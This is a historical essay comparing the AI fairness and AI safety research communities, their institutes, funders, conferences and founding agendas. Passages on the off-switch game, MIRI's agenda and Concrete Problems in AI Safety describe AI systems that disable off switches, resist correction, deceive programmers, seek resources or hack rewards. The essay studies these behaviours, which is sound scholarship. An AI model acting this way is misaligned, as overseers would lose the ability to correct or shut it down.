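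At the end of the talk they announced a new research institute in New York, with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) as its first partner. The institute officially launched at New York University on 15 November 2017. *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, published by NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, lists six NYU schools as partners, while Quartz counted eight. The advisory board included a justice of the California Supreme Court, the head of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, and the Harvard computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. Quartz also named Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, as a board member, and reported that the founders initially planned to hire somewhat fewer than 100 researchers.

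A month before the launch, Crawford, Whittaker and two colleagues published a report with ten recommendations. They wanted courts, hospitals, welfare agencies and schools to stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot inspect, and switch to ones open to validation, audits or public review. Solon Barocas, who had co-founded FAT/ML, was one of the report's editors. In the press release from the AI Now Institute (2017), Whittaker complained that people who talk about the risks of AI tend "to focus on the distant future".

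### What AI Now meant by safety

The new institute's four research areas were bias and inclusion, labour and automation, rights and liberties, and "safety and critical infrastructure". Quartz described the last, which sounds like common ground with the safety community, as making sure that "healthcare decisions are made safely and without bias". An early description of the institute, preserved in the database LittleSis, lists the area without explaining it. The press release for the 2017 report includes labour, bias and rights among the report's main subjects, but has ethics and governance in place of safety.

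The examples and recommendations make the meaning clearer. One example was an AI system for sorting pneumonia patients by urgency. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center found that it was missing a major risk factor for severe complications. In *Let's begin by removing 'black box' algorithms from core public agencies*, the institute recommended that developers run trials before release and publish their methods and results. Because laboratory tests miss some errors, it also said companies should have further duties after release. Crawford and Whittaker had also cited a proposal by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman for a National Algorithm Safety Board.

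This is safety in the sense people apply to medicines and aircraft. It overlaps with the safety community's interest in accidents, and a researcher in either community could have studied the pneumonia system. It does not cover machines that resist being switched off. AI Now's founders wanted tests for products that hospitals and courts were already buying, and had little patience with discussion of more distant dangers.

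### The dispute over independence

Rodrigo Ochigame, a graduate student who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab for 14 months, made the case against company-funded research in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), published in The Intercept. A government can leave a technology unregulated, require technical adjustments that hardly affect profits, or restrict and ban it. Ochigame argued that technology companies could accept the first two and paid for research on "ethical AI" to prevent the third. San Francisco and several other cities had banned facial recognition, for instance, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that required tests for bias. Research on how to make a system less biased may therefore strengthen the case for keeping it.

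Most of Ochigame's inside evidence came from the Partnership on AI, an industry-founded group that the Media Lab belonged to. In 2018 the Partnership's staff drafted advice for California on algorithms that help decide who stays in jail before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues opposed such algorithms altogether, but the draft focused on minimum standards for using them. Joichi Ito, the lab's director, complained privately that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say".

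Ochigame had much less evidence against Data & Society and AI Now. Ochigame wrote in a single sentence that a Microsoft researcher directed Data & Society, which began with a Microsoft grant, and that another Microsoft researcher co-founded AI Now, which took money from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind. The description of Data & Society's leadership was imprecise, since Haven was by then executive director and boyd was president of the board. The funding is not in doubt. InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute*, a profile on a partisan website, repeats AI Now's own list of past funders, which includes Microsoft Research and DeepMind. But Ochigame described no case in which a company had changed either institute's findings.

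Funding can also influence research by leading researchers to avoid questions that would embarrass a sponsor, and a study that nobody undertakes leaves no record. Crawford and Whittaker's 2017 talk singled out Uber, the data company Palantir and the body-camera maker Axon, but mentioned neither Google nor Microsoft. Their demand that courts give up black-box systems was strict, but it was not a permanent ban, and Ochigame noted that none of the Partnership's major companies sold risk scores for pretrial decisions. However, one talk is weak evidence, and the following year Whittaker helped to organise protests against Google while still working there, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company had bought her silence.

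The institutes replied that funders did not control their work. In its 2017–18 annual report, Data & Society thanked Microsoft for its support and stated that it refused money that would expose its work to outside interference. It promised to protect its researchers' independence in their "individual funding relationships", which left room for company grants. Independence in this sense meant a separate non-profit with its own board, whose researchers decided what to publish but could still take company money or hold company jobs. AI Now, by contrast, belonged to a university. Microsoft Research's page for the *AI Now 2017 Report* lists it among the company's own publications, with a note that the recommendations reflect the institute's views.

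Microsoft made its last grant to Data & Society in 2017, two years before Ochigame's article. The institute tightened its funding policy in January 2020. It had previously promised only to resist interference, but it now also turns down anonymous gifts and donors whose perceived influence might call its integrity into question. boyd, meanwhile, kept her post at Microsoft Research.

AI Now's leaders say that no funder, past or present, has dictated their topics or findings, and they cite their publications as proof. This only partly answers Ochigame, who accepted that individual researchers could be sincere but thought companies gained respectability from the association anyway. Relying on foundations does not fully avoid the problem, because much of their money also comes from technology. The network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar supported Data & Society, and Ochigame disclosed that Omidyar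 also funds The Intercept.

### The two institutes in 2026

AI Now has moved further from the industry. It became independent in mid-2022 and takes no corporate money. Another non-profit, Aspiration, was still its fiscal sponsor in late 2025, but by November 2026 AI Now described itself as a charity in its own right. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West run it, and Whittaker is chief adviser. Crawford was no longer active there by mid-2024, according to InfluenceWatch.

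The AI Now Institute now focuses mainly on challenging the power of the largest technology companies, the subject of its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. Kak testified to Congress in May 2025 against a ten-year ban on state enforcement of AI rules. In October 2026, the institute co-hosted an event with New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani.

Data & Society has changed less. It had about 45 full-time staff in 2024, when MacArthur awarded it another $1.4 million over three years. boyd left the board in March 2023 and became an adviser. In 2026, Data & Society's *Our Research Programs* still lists labour and the use of AI "on the ground", along with newer work on climate and on methods for assessing an algorithm's effects before and after an organisation adopts it.

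AI Now has also continued to work on safety, and "Safety & Security" is one of its current research areas. Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, has written about the military use of commercial AI. The list of recent work in *AI Now Is Hiring a Local Policy Researcher/Land Use Expert* includes her April 2025 report on what weaker AI safety rules could mean for national security.

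## The research institutes of the safety community

The fairness community could point to people whom a program had already harmed, but the safety community had to argue from a forecast. Its members reasoned that AI systems might one day exceed human ability at nearly everything, and that someone had to work out beforehand how to give them the right goals, because a capable enough system with the wrong goals might prevent people from correcting it. Almost nobody was working on the problem. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was considering whether to fund such work, laid out the case in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) and conceded that the central argument was "highly speculative".

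### Why start before the systems exist

In *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, his slides for a January 2015 conference, Russell imagined an alien civilisation e-mailing humanity to say it would arrive in 30 to 50 years. Humanity replied with an out-of-office message. Russell granted that few AI researchers thought superintelligence was imminent, but he did not trust anyone to predict a breakthrough. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The anecdote shows how badly an expert can misjudge his own field, but it is not evidence that AI researchers were misjudging theirs.

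As in the paperclip story, the danger Russell described does not require malice. If an objective leaves out something people value, the plan that best meets the objective often pushes that thing to an extreme. For example, a delivery scheduler that optimizes only for speed will cut the drivers' sleep as far as it can. A very capable system would also have reason to seek money and computing power, because they help with nearly any goal.

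GiveWell also argued that nobody knew how to show that a system was safe if it acted in many settings and changed as it learned, whereas engineers can show that a bridge is safe because it has only a few jobs to do. Its staff also had doubts. The argument assumes a system that chooses its own actions, and advanced AI might first arrive as a tool that only answers questions. Progress might also be slow enough to give warning, as in chess, where programs took decades to get from the level of good players to that of the champion. Early work might be wasted if later researchers could do it better with the real systems in front of them. GiveWell still favoured preparing, because a research field takes years to build and the stakes were so large. It had looked for good arguments against preparing and found them largely unconvincing, but its two main advisers on the subject, Dario Amodei and Jacob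 Steinhardt, both worked on AI safety.

The claim of neglect was easier to check. MIRI took in $1,237,557 in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about $1 million in 2013. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported grants of $8,700 and $49,310 to study when human-level AI might arrive, enough to pay one part-time researcher until September 2016. These sums were small for a problem that might concern human survival, but not unusually small for a new field, since MacArthur's first two grants to Data & Society together came to about as much as one year of MIRI's revenue.

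### MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute

MIRI's researchers used more mathematics, formal logic and philosophy than most people in machine learning. In a project summary published in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, MIRI's Benja Fallenstein compared their work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's derivation of the rocket equation in 1903, long before anyone could build a rocket that reached space. Fallenstein wanted to study highly simplified models of powerful AI systems, including a "corrigible" one that would not resist its programmers' attempts to fix errors in its goals.

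One problem concerned programs that improve themselves. Suppose a program will rewrite itself only if it can prove that the new version is safe. The new version will also act on proofs, so the old one must establish that those proofs will be reliable. But Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent proof system above a modest strength can prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that a dangerous action is safe. The program therefore cannot prove that a successor is safe, even if the successor reasons in the same way. Ramana Kumar, who worked on formally verified software, planned to build toy agents that used partial solutions to this problem. Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss AI lab IDSIA thought the approach unpromising. He argued that proofs about idealised machines rest on unrealistic assumptions about the world, and he preferred to let a system change in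 small, reversible steps and test each one against experience.

Most machine learning researchers found this kind of work of little use because it rarely dealt with the systems they were building. From late 2018, MIRI also kept most of its new results private.

The Future of Humanity Institute combined philosophy with forecasting and some computer science. Owain Evans worked there on how a machine could infer what people want from their behaviour. The usual methods assume that people choose optimally, so a program might infer that a student who puts off an essay wants to fail. Evans wanted algorithms that allow for procrastination, ignorance and impulse. Stuart Armstrong worked with DeepMind on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. Nick Bostrom had moved towards policy, and the institute reported that he spoke in 2017 about how the problems of controlling and governing AI interact.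 The institute's research director, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, had by then raised more than $2.5 million.

Both institutes drew on a small pool of people. Andrew Critch, a mathematician at MIRI, had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught people to notice errors in their own reasoning, and a related summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers. In 2015 the centre and the summer programme each received money to interest young people in AI safety. The centre got $111,757, mainly for a workshop for 45 promising AI students, and the summer programme got $88,050 to teach pupils at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Data & Society meanwhile chose its fellows from quite different professions. A young researcher was therefore unlikely to come across both communities through these programmes and fellowships, whatever he or she thought of their arguments.

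Many of these people also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. The evaluator GiveWell disclosed its staff's ties to grant applicants in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, and his predecessor, Luke Muehlhauser, had become a GiveWell analyst. Five applicants were current or former employees or associates of the Future of Humanity Institute, where another GiveWell analyst had worked. The field was so small that almost anyone qualified to judge a proposal would know its author, but members of such a network also tend to find people they already know.

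### The Future of Life Institute and Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute tried to reach beyond this circle. Its founders were the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, the statistician Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who also gave money to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Volunteers ran it. Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, described an opening panel discussion on 24 May, moderated by the actor Alan Alda, which covered synthetic biology, personal genetics and economic inequality as well as AI.

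Seven months later the institute brought leading AI researchers to San Juan, Puerto Rico. It admitted no journalists, and nobody could share a talk without the speaker's permission. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organising committee included Russell, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Peter Norvig of Google and the three founders of DeepMind. The participants discussed how to spread the economic gains from AI, when human-level AI might arrive, and whether machines might improve themselves at a runaway pace. Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke on the last question, and Yudkowsky was on the panel. The schedule also set aside two hours each day for informal conversation on the beach.

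The final morning was on law and ethics. According to the programme, if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual deaths on American roads, their makers would receive "16000 lawsuits" instead of thank-you notes. The programme also listed liability, crime, and military and financial systems, but not discrimination. The first FAT/ML workshop had met three weeks earlier, but neither its two organisers nor boyd, Crawford or Whittaker are named in the programme or under the group photograph.

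The conference led to an open letter on robust and beneficial AI, which more than 8,000 people eventually signed. GiveWell was unsure how many of the well-known signatories thought the risk of losing control of AI deserved research. Its staff took the letter as a reason for concern either way, because experts who signed without caring about the risk were evidently not examining it.

### The 37 grants

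Musk gave the institute $10 million for research soon after the conference. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015) announced on 15 January that most of the money would go to technical work and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. Nearly 300 teams applied, and the institute announced 37 winners just before the release of the film *Terminator Genisys*.

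Musk capped the first round of grants from his gift at $6 million and wanted the money paid out evenly over three years, which made one-year projects awkward to fund. The Open Philanthropy Project, a collaboration between GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, added $1,186,000, partly to solve this. Reviewers had advised finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance. GiveWell thought this pressure on budgets might have led some strong groups to withdraw, and might help explain why the winners included little work on deep learning. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy.

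None of the 37 summaries that the Future of Life Institute published mentions discrimination against a social group. Four use the word "bias" or a variant of it, always for errors in human judgement. Two projects came close to the fairness community's subjects. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University wanted robots to explain their decisions, and Vincent Conitzer of Duke University hoped that a machine trained in moral judgement could help people notice their own partiality. A third project, by Benjamin Rubinstein, proposed tools to find weak points in technologies that people have an incentive to cheat. His examples included online advertising and credit scoring, which Sweeney and the speakers at FAT/ML had studied because of what those systems might do to people.

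The institute also funded work on present-day problems, so a preference for the distant future does not fully explain the omission. It paid Heather Roff to study how to keep weapons under meaningful human control, which she described as already a pressing issue, and Michael Wellman to study trading programs that already dominated financial markets. Other winners worked on legal liability and unemployment. Perhaps no fairness researcher applied, but this cannot be checked because the unsuccessful proposals are confidential. The suggested topics GiveWell quoted from the institute's call for proposals included privacy, weapons and the labour market but not discrimination, so someone working on biased risk scores had little reason to think the money was for them.

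### Asilomar, January 2017

Two years later the institute held a larger meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on limits to genetic engineering in 1975. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists a workshop for grant winners from 3 to 5 January, followed by a conference that ended on the 8th and produced the Asilomar principles. This time the fairness community was represented. *Participants & Attendees* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) includes biographies of about 150 people, among them Crawford and Whittaker, who founded AI Now later that year. Only Crawford's biography mentions discrimination.

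Crawford spoke on the last morning, on a panel about AI and law with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Google's general counsel, Kent Walker. Its stated topic was how to make legal systems, treaties and algorithms "more fair, ethical and efficient", a wider question than the one about lawsuits in Puerto Rico. Anthony Romero, the head of the ACLU, was on another panel that morning, and by the summer the ACLU was AI Now's first partner. Tim Hwang, who attended for Google, had led a MacArthur-funded project on machine intelligence. Barocas, Hardt and boyd were not listed as attendees.

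So the founders of at least one fairness institute, AI Now, had met much of the safety community's leadership before they opened it. When Whittaker complained in October 2017 that people who discuss AI's risks tend to focus on the distant future, she had recently attended a conference with an afternoon session on superintelligence. Ignorance of the safety community's arguments cannot explain why AI Now took a different direction.

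### Russell's centre at Berkeley

Russell told the audience in Puerto Rico that designing safe AI should be as natural a part of computer science as containment is of fusion research, and added, "It isn't 'Ethics of AI', it's common sense!" In August 2016 he opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy gave it about $5.5 million, and it had partners at Cornell and the University of Michigan. It aimed to develop provably beneficial AI, meaning AI whose designers can prove, under stated assumptions, that people will be better off with it.

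CHAI gave the safety community a base in a leading computer science department, where doctoral students could work on alignment and publish in the field's usual venues. It kept some ties to the older institutes (Critch held posts at both CHAI and MIRI) but was closer to ordinary machine learning. One of its main ideas was that a machine should try to satisfy people's preferences while remaining unsure what they are, treating what people do as evidence of those preferences, rather than start with a fixed objective.

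### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to a machine that people may want to turn off. Some researchers had argued that a machine would resist being turned off only if someone had programmed it to preserve itself. Russell answered that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Soares and others had tried to alter a robot's objective to make it accept being switched off, but at best the robot became indifferent between disabling the switch and turning itself off.

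In the game, a robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing human control, it can turn itself off, or it can tell a human what it intends to do and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it does not know exactly what that is.

Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Being off is worth 0. The table shows the average result of each choice, along with two cases where the human makes mistakes.

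| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a human who is always right | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Ask a human who errs 10% of the time | +9 | −1 | 5 |
| Ask a human who flips a coin | +5 | −5 | 1 |

If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it first asks a human who always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone, which is the expected loss she prevents by stopping the bad action. It defers to her because her decision contains information it lacks, not because it has a separate wish to obey.

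Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in general. If the human is rational, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The robot's only goal is the human's benefit.
- She knows whether the action is good for her and decides accordingly.
- The robot understands that her decision depends on this, and does not treat the switch as a random failure, like a lightning strike.
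- Asking costs nothing, even in time.

The second assumption is the most doubtful. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, asking yields 6 − 10e. That is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the action is bad. So in this example, the robot should defer to the human as long as she makes mistakes less often than the robot would by acting at once.

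A more confident robot is therefore harder to control. If it believes there is a 0.99 probability that the action is good, acting has an expected value of 9.8 and asking a perfect human has an expected value of 9.9. If the human errs more than 1 per cent of the time, the robot does better by disabling the switch. This may be the right decision if the robot's confidence is justified. The paper gives the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is confident and wrong will make the same calculation and also disable the switch.

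The paper finds the same trade-off with a more realistic model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Later work complicated this result but did not overturn it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) noted that a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that when the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. It also warned against building AI on models that ignore uncertainty.

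The result is typical of the safety community's technical work in these years. It is exact, it applies to machines that do not yet exist, and its practical value depends on whether anyone can build a robot that satisfies the assumptions. It also models only one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left adding a second person for future work, and Russell had listed differences in values between individuals and cultures among the obvious difficulties. The cases that the fairness community studied already involved a second person. A court's risk score, for example, serves the judge, who can ignore it, but it also affects the defendant, who has no power to reject it.

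### The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened at Cambridge in October 2016 to study both the short-term and the long-term effects of AI. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, provided £10 million, and the centre's partners were Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Researchers there could study decision systems already in use without having to show that the work was relevant to superintelligence.

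The Leverhulme centre grew out of the safety community's network. Its academic director, the philosopher Huw Price, also directed the academic work of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which he had co-founded in 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees and Tallinn. CSER (2017) called the new centre and the Future of Humanity Institute its sister organisations. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran CSER, also led the Leverhulme centre's project on policy and responsible innovation. The Leverhulme centre's executive director, Stephen Cave, was a philosopher and former diplomat. Marta Halina, who studied how apes understand other minds, coordinated a project on kinds of intelligence.

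Adrian Weller, a machine learning researcher and one of the centre's executive fellows, came closest to combining the two sets of concerns. He had a grant from the Future of Life Institute to study AI systems that police other AI systems, and he also worked on interpretability, ethics and social policy. But the biographies of the centre's staff at Asilomar show more links to research on existential risk than to research on discrimination, so in early 2017 the centre had only partly carried out its plan to combine the two.

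Belfield, who worked at the existential-risk centre and was an associate fellow of the Leverhulme centre, treated researchers from both communities as a single AI community in 2020. That idea probably seemed more natural in Cambridge than in New York.

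## Founding documents and the problems they left out

Between December 2014 and October 2016, fairness and AI safety researchers produced research agendas, a call for papers, an open letter and a set of principles describing what they wanted other people to work on. They did this partly to attract colleagues and money. Such documents have to leave out most subjects, for various reasons. Their writers may lack space, be content to leave a subject to others, or think it is too early to work on it. They may also think that attention to a subject does harm by drawing people away from something more urgent. Only this last reason turns two research fields into rivals, and it appears in these documents once, in an October 2016 article from the fairness side.

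### Algorithms and agents

Barocas and Hardt's abstract for the first FAT/ML workshop, available in the NeurIPS archive, described growing anxiety about machine learning in "consequential decision-making" across commerce, employment, healthcare, education and policing. They took two worries from the White House review of big data. One was unintended discrimination against disadvantaged groups, and the other was that an "impenetrable set of algorithms" could threaten people's autonomy. They were writing about tools that organisations use on people, and one of their questions was how to test whether an existing classifier complies with a policy.

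Eleven days after that workshop, on 23 December, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced a very different programme. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote about "agents", systems that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. Like Russell, they expected a superintelligent agent to have reasons to seek resources, even ones that people were using. They thought it would also have reasons to deceive programmers who tried to correct it. Their introduction lists fairness among the human motives that such an agent would probably lack.

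Soares and Fallenstein did not trust testing to reveal such behaviour in time. They cited an experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted a theory of reliable agents before anyone built a very capable agent. They pointed out that although no chess program examines every possible continuation of a game, programmers need the idea of such a search to know what their shortcuts approximate.

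The choice between "algorithm" and "agent" affects who has to answer for a bad result. *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, by Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues, addresses developers and product managers and starts from the premise that "there is always a human ultimately responsible". Its thirteen authors included Barocas and a Google employee. It sets out five principles (responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness) and asks developers to write a statement of each system's social impact, review it at the design stage, before launch and after launch, and publish it at launch. The statement would name a person who answers for the system's effects and include a "sunset plan" for managing the algorithm and its data, which might have to cover the time after the company stops maintaining the product.

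Under these principles, retiring a system is a management task, but Soares and Fallenstein treated it as an unsolved problem in mathematics. They wanted to find preferences that would make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to press the button itself or stop others from pressing it. Each view suits the systems it was meant for. A bank can withdraw a credit model whenever it likes, whereas programmers might have little control over an agent that can acquire new hardware and create other agents.

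By 2016 the two communities had come to use similar vocabulary, but they still disagreed about which problems deserved attention. Leading safety researchers were writing about "machine learning systems", and Crawford was writing about "AI".

### The law and ethics list

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the open letter that followed the Puerto Rico conference, was about AI in general. Galef announced it on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). Its signatories, including Mustafa Suleyman, who later advised AI Now, agreed that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", but did not say who "we" were.

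The letter came with a list of research topics, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out at length in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Much of it concerned the short term. Under law and ethics they listed legal liability for self-driving cars, ethical trade-offs by machines, autonomous weapons, privacy, and the professional duties of computer scientists. They did not list discrimination by automated decisions. They mentioned race, class and gender in the part on economics, where they warned that automation might widen income gaps along those lines. They also expected AI to disrupt finance, insurance and consumer markets, whose scoring models the FAT/ML speakers had been examining. They asked which markets were most open to disruption, but not how the models would treat customers.

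"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" warned readers that its list was incomplete, so the omission of discrimination should not be read as a judgement that it did not matter. The paper also had feedback from someone who knew the subject, the legal scholar Ryan Calo, whom it thanked and whose proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission it cited. Calo later co-wrote the article that accused AI researchers of overlooking deployed systems, but what he advised in 2015 is unknown. Still, a researcher who wanted to know what the safety community would support could have read the whole list without learning that biased risk scores were a research problem.

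Russell and colleagues sorted most of the technical work by the question an engineer might ask: "Did I build the system right?" (verification), "Did I build the right system?" (validity), and whether a system that turns out wrong can still be fixed (control). A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible could pass verification but fail on validity, because it can empty its container onto the floor and collect the same dirt again. All three questions assume that someone will build the system. Many in the fairness community wanted to ask first whether a court or a police force should have such a system at all.

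The safety authors did notice the problem of whose wishes a machine should serve. Soares and Fallenstein described an agent that learns its operators' preferences, and added in a footnote that these might instead be the preferences of all humans or "all sapient creatures". They saw great danger in a few people controlling a superintelligent system, but they put the ethical questions aside. They argued that a method for teaching a machine any values at all would be important regardless of the answers. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a safety agenda, lists as a gap that Soares and Fallenstein's research directions do not directly address systems with several stakeholders. It also suggests that the law and ethics section by Russell and colleagues can be read as dealing with such systems.

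MIRI later adopted a second agenda, on machine learning, and planned to spend about half its time on it. The aim was still to align a system's behaviour "with the interests of the operators". This does not address discrimination that the operator intends, as when a lender wants to avoid minority customers.

### The cleaning robot

In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to connect safety to the machine learning of the day (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* covers accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to explain five research problems.

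Two of the problems arise when the designer writes down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase in its way, which is a negative side effect. A robot rewarded for finding no mess may disable its own vision, which is reward hacking. Another problem, scalable oversight, arises when the designer can recognise good behaviour but cannot practically check it often. A cleaning robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it cannot ask the staff about every object. The other two problems concern learning. Safe exploration means, for example, trying out ways to mop without ever putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Distributional shift means that conditions differ from those in training, so harsh cleaning materials that worked well in a factory may do damage in an office.

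Side effects are hard to prevent. A designer can penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but an office contains many other things it could break. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising any change from the room's original state, but recognised that the robot would then also resist changes made by other people. Another option is to compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can be harmful too, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

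Another of their proposals assumes that "the environment is already pretty good according to our preferences", so an unplanned change is more likely to be bad than good. This assumption is reasonable in an office, but it would be a poor one for much of what the fairness community studied, where existing conditions were often the problem. For example, a lending model instructed to change as little as possible would leave a redlined neighbourhood unchanged.

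Amodei and colleagues came closer to the fairness community's concerns when they described side effects as a stand-in for harm to other people. Ideally, they wrote, a system would understand everyone affected by its actions and avoid harming their interests. They thought such practical systems were a long way off.

Distributional shift overlaps most with fairness research, and a small calculation shows where the two concerns part. Take again a lending model that misjudges 5 per cent of majority applicants and 30 per cent of minority applicants, who make up a tenth of the total. Its overall error rate is 7.5 per cent. Suppose the lender now opens a branch where half the applicants belong to the minority. If the error rate within each group stays the same, the overall rate at the new branch is

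0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%.

The lender could have predicted this from its old records by importance weighting, one of the methods that Amodei and colleagues reviewed. The method weights each past case by how common such cases are in the new setting relative to the old one. Each minority case therefore counts 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 times, and each majority case counts 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 times. This works only if applicants with the same characteristics repay at the same rate in both settings. Amodei and colleagues called this kind of assumption very strong and untestable, and worried that a system relying on it could fail without anyone noticing.

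A safety researcher sees the problem as starting at the new branch, where the model does much worse than its builders expected. But the model has always misjudged 30 per cent of minority applicants, so a fairness researcher sees no change there.

The same gap appears in an experiment Amodei and colleagues proposed. Speech recognition systems of the time did badly on noisy or accented speech and were usually overconfident about it. The experiment would aim for confidence that matched accuracy on such recordings, "if not necessarily good results". A telephone service built this way could detect when it had probably misheard a caller with a strong accent and avoid acting on the mistake, but the caller would still have to repeat herself more often than other people do.

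Near its end, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed fairness under "Related Problems in Safety", together with privacy, security, abuse, transparency and policy. It cited six works on fairness and called research on all these topics urgent and promising, but said a full survey was beyond its scope. Its tone was cooler towards part of the safety community. It listed MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute under "Futurist Community", and said that extreme scenarios about superintelligence can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

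### The charge of distraction

AI Now's founders limited their scope to the near future. Their first symposium, in July 2016, had "in the Near-Term" in its full title, and the AI Now Institute lists its themes as inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare. NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* attributes this focus to crucial decisions due in the next five to ten years. That is a good reason to hurry, but it implies nothing about whether other people should study later decades. Campolo and colleagues' 2017 report for the institute also kept to the "present and near future".

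Crawford and Calo (2016) went further that October in "There is a blind spot in AI research", published in *Nature*. They wrote that hospitals and courts were already using AI, but that there were no agreed methods for assessing its lasting effects on people. They were open to the idea that AI could reduce human prejudice, but wrote that in some settings its disadvantages fell mostly on groups that were already badly off, citing "Big Data's Disparate Impact", a law review article by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst.

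"There Is a Blind Spot in AI Research", a 2016 article in *Nature* by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, sorted existing responses to concerns about AI's social and ethical effects into three groups and placed the safety community's work in two of them. It listed *Superintelligence* under "thought experiments", together with the old puzzle of whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. It listed the research on interruptible systems by Stuart Armstrong and a DeepMind colleague under "deploy and comply", as a "red button" that Google had proposed, alongside Google's hasty correction of an image-recognition program that had labelled a black couple as gorillas. The article thus presented one of the safety community's main technical problems to *Nature*'s readers as an example of a company trying to avoid scrutiny.

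Crawford and Calo called all three responses valuable but insufficient. Designers who consult future users about their values, for example, usually assume the system will go ahead. Crawford and Calo wanted a "social-systems analysis" that covers everyone a system affects, from its conception to its regulation. For the Chicago police's list of people likely to be involved in a shooting, researchers would examine the history behind the police data and ask residents about it. They would also check whether the police used similar methods to find officers likely to commit misconduct.

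According to the summary printed above Crawford and Calo's article, fears about future AI are drawing researchers away from the risks of systems in use. An editor may have worded the summary, since it refers to Crawford and Calo in the third person. In the article itself, they wrote that hypothetical situations had "dominated the public debate", which is a claim about the public more than about researchers. They gave no figures for either claim. To show that researchers were being distracted, they would have needed evidence that people working on superintelligence would otherwise have studied courts and hospitals. Little in MIRI's agenda, which covers problems in logic and decision theory, suggests that MIRI's researchers would have done so.

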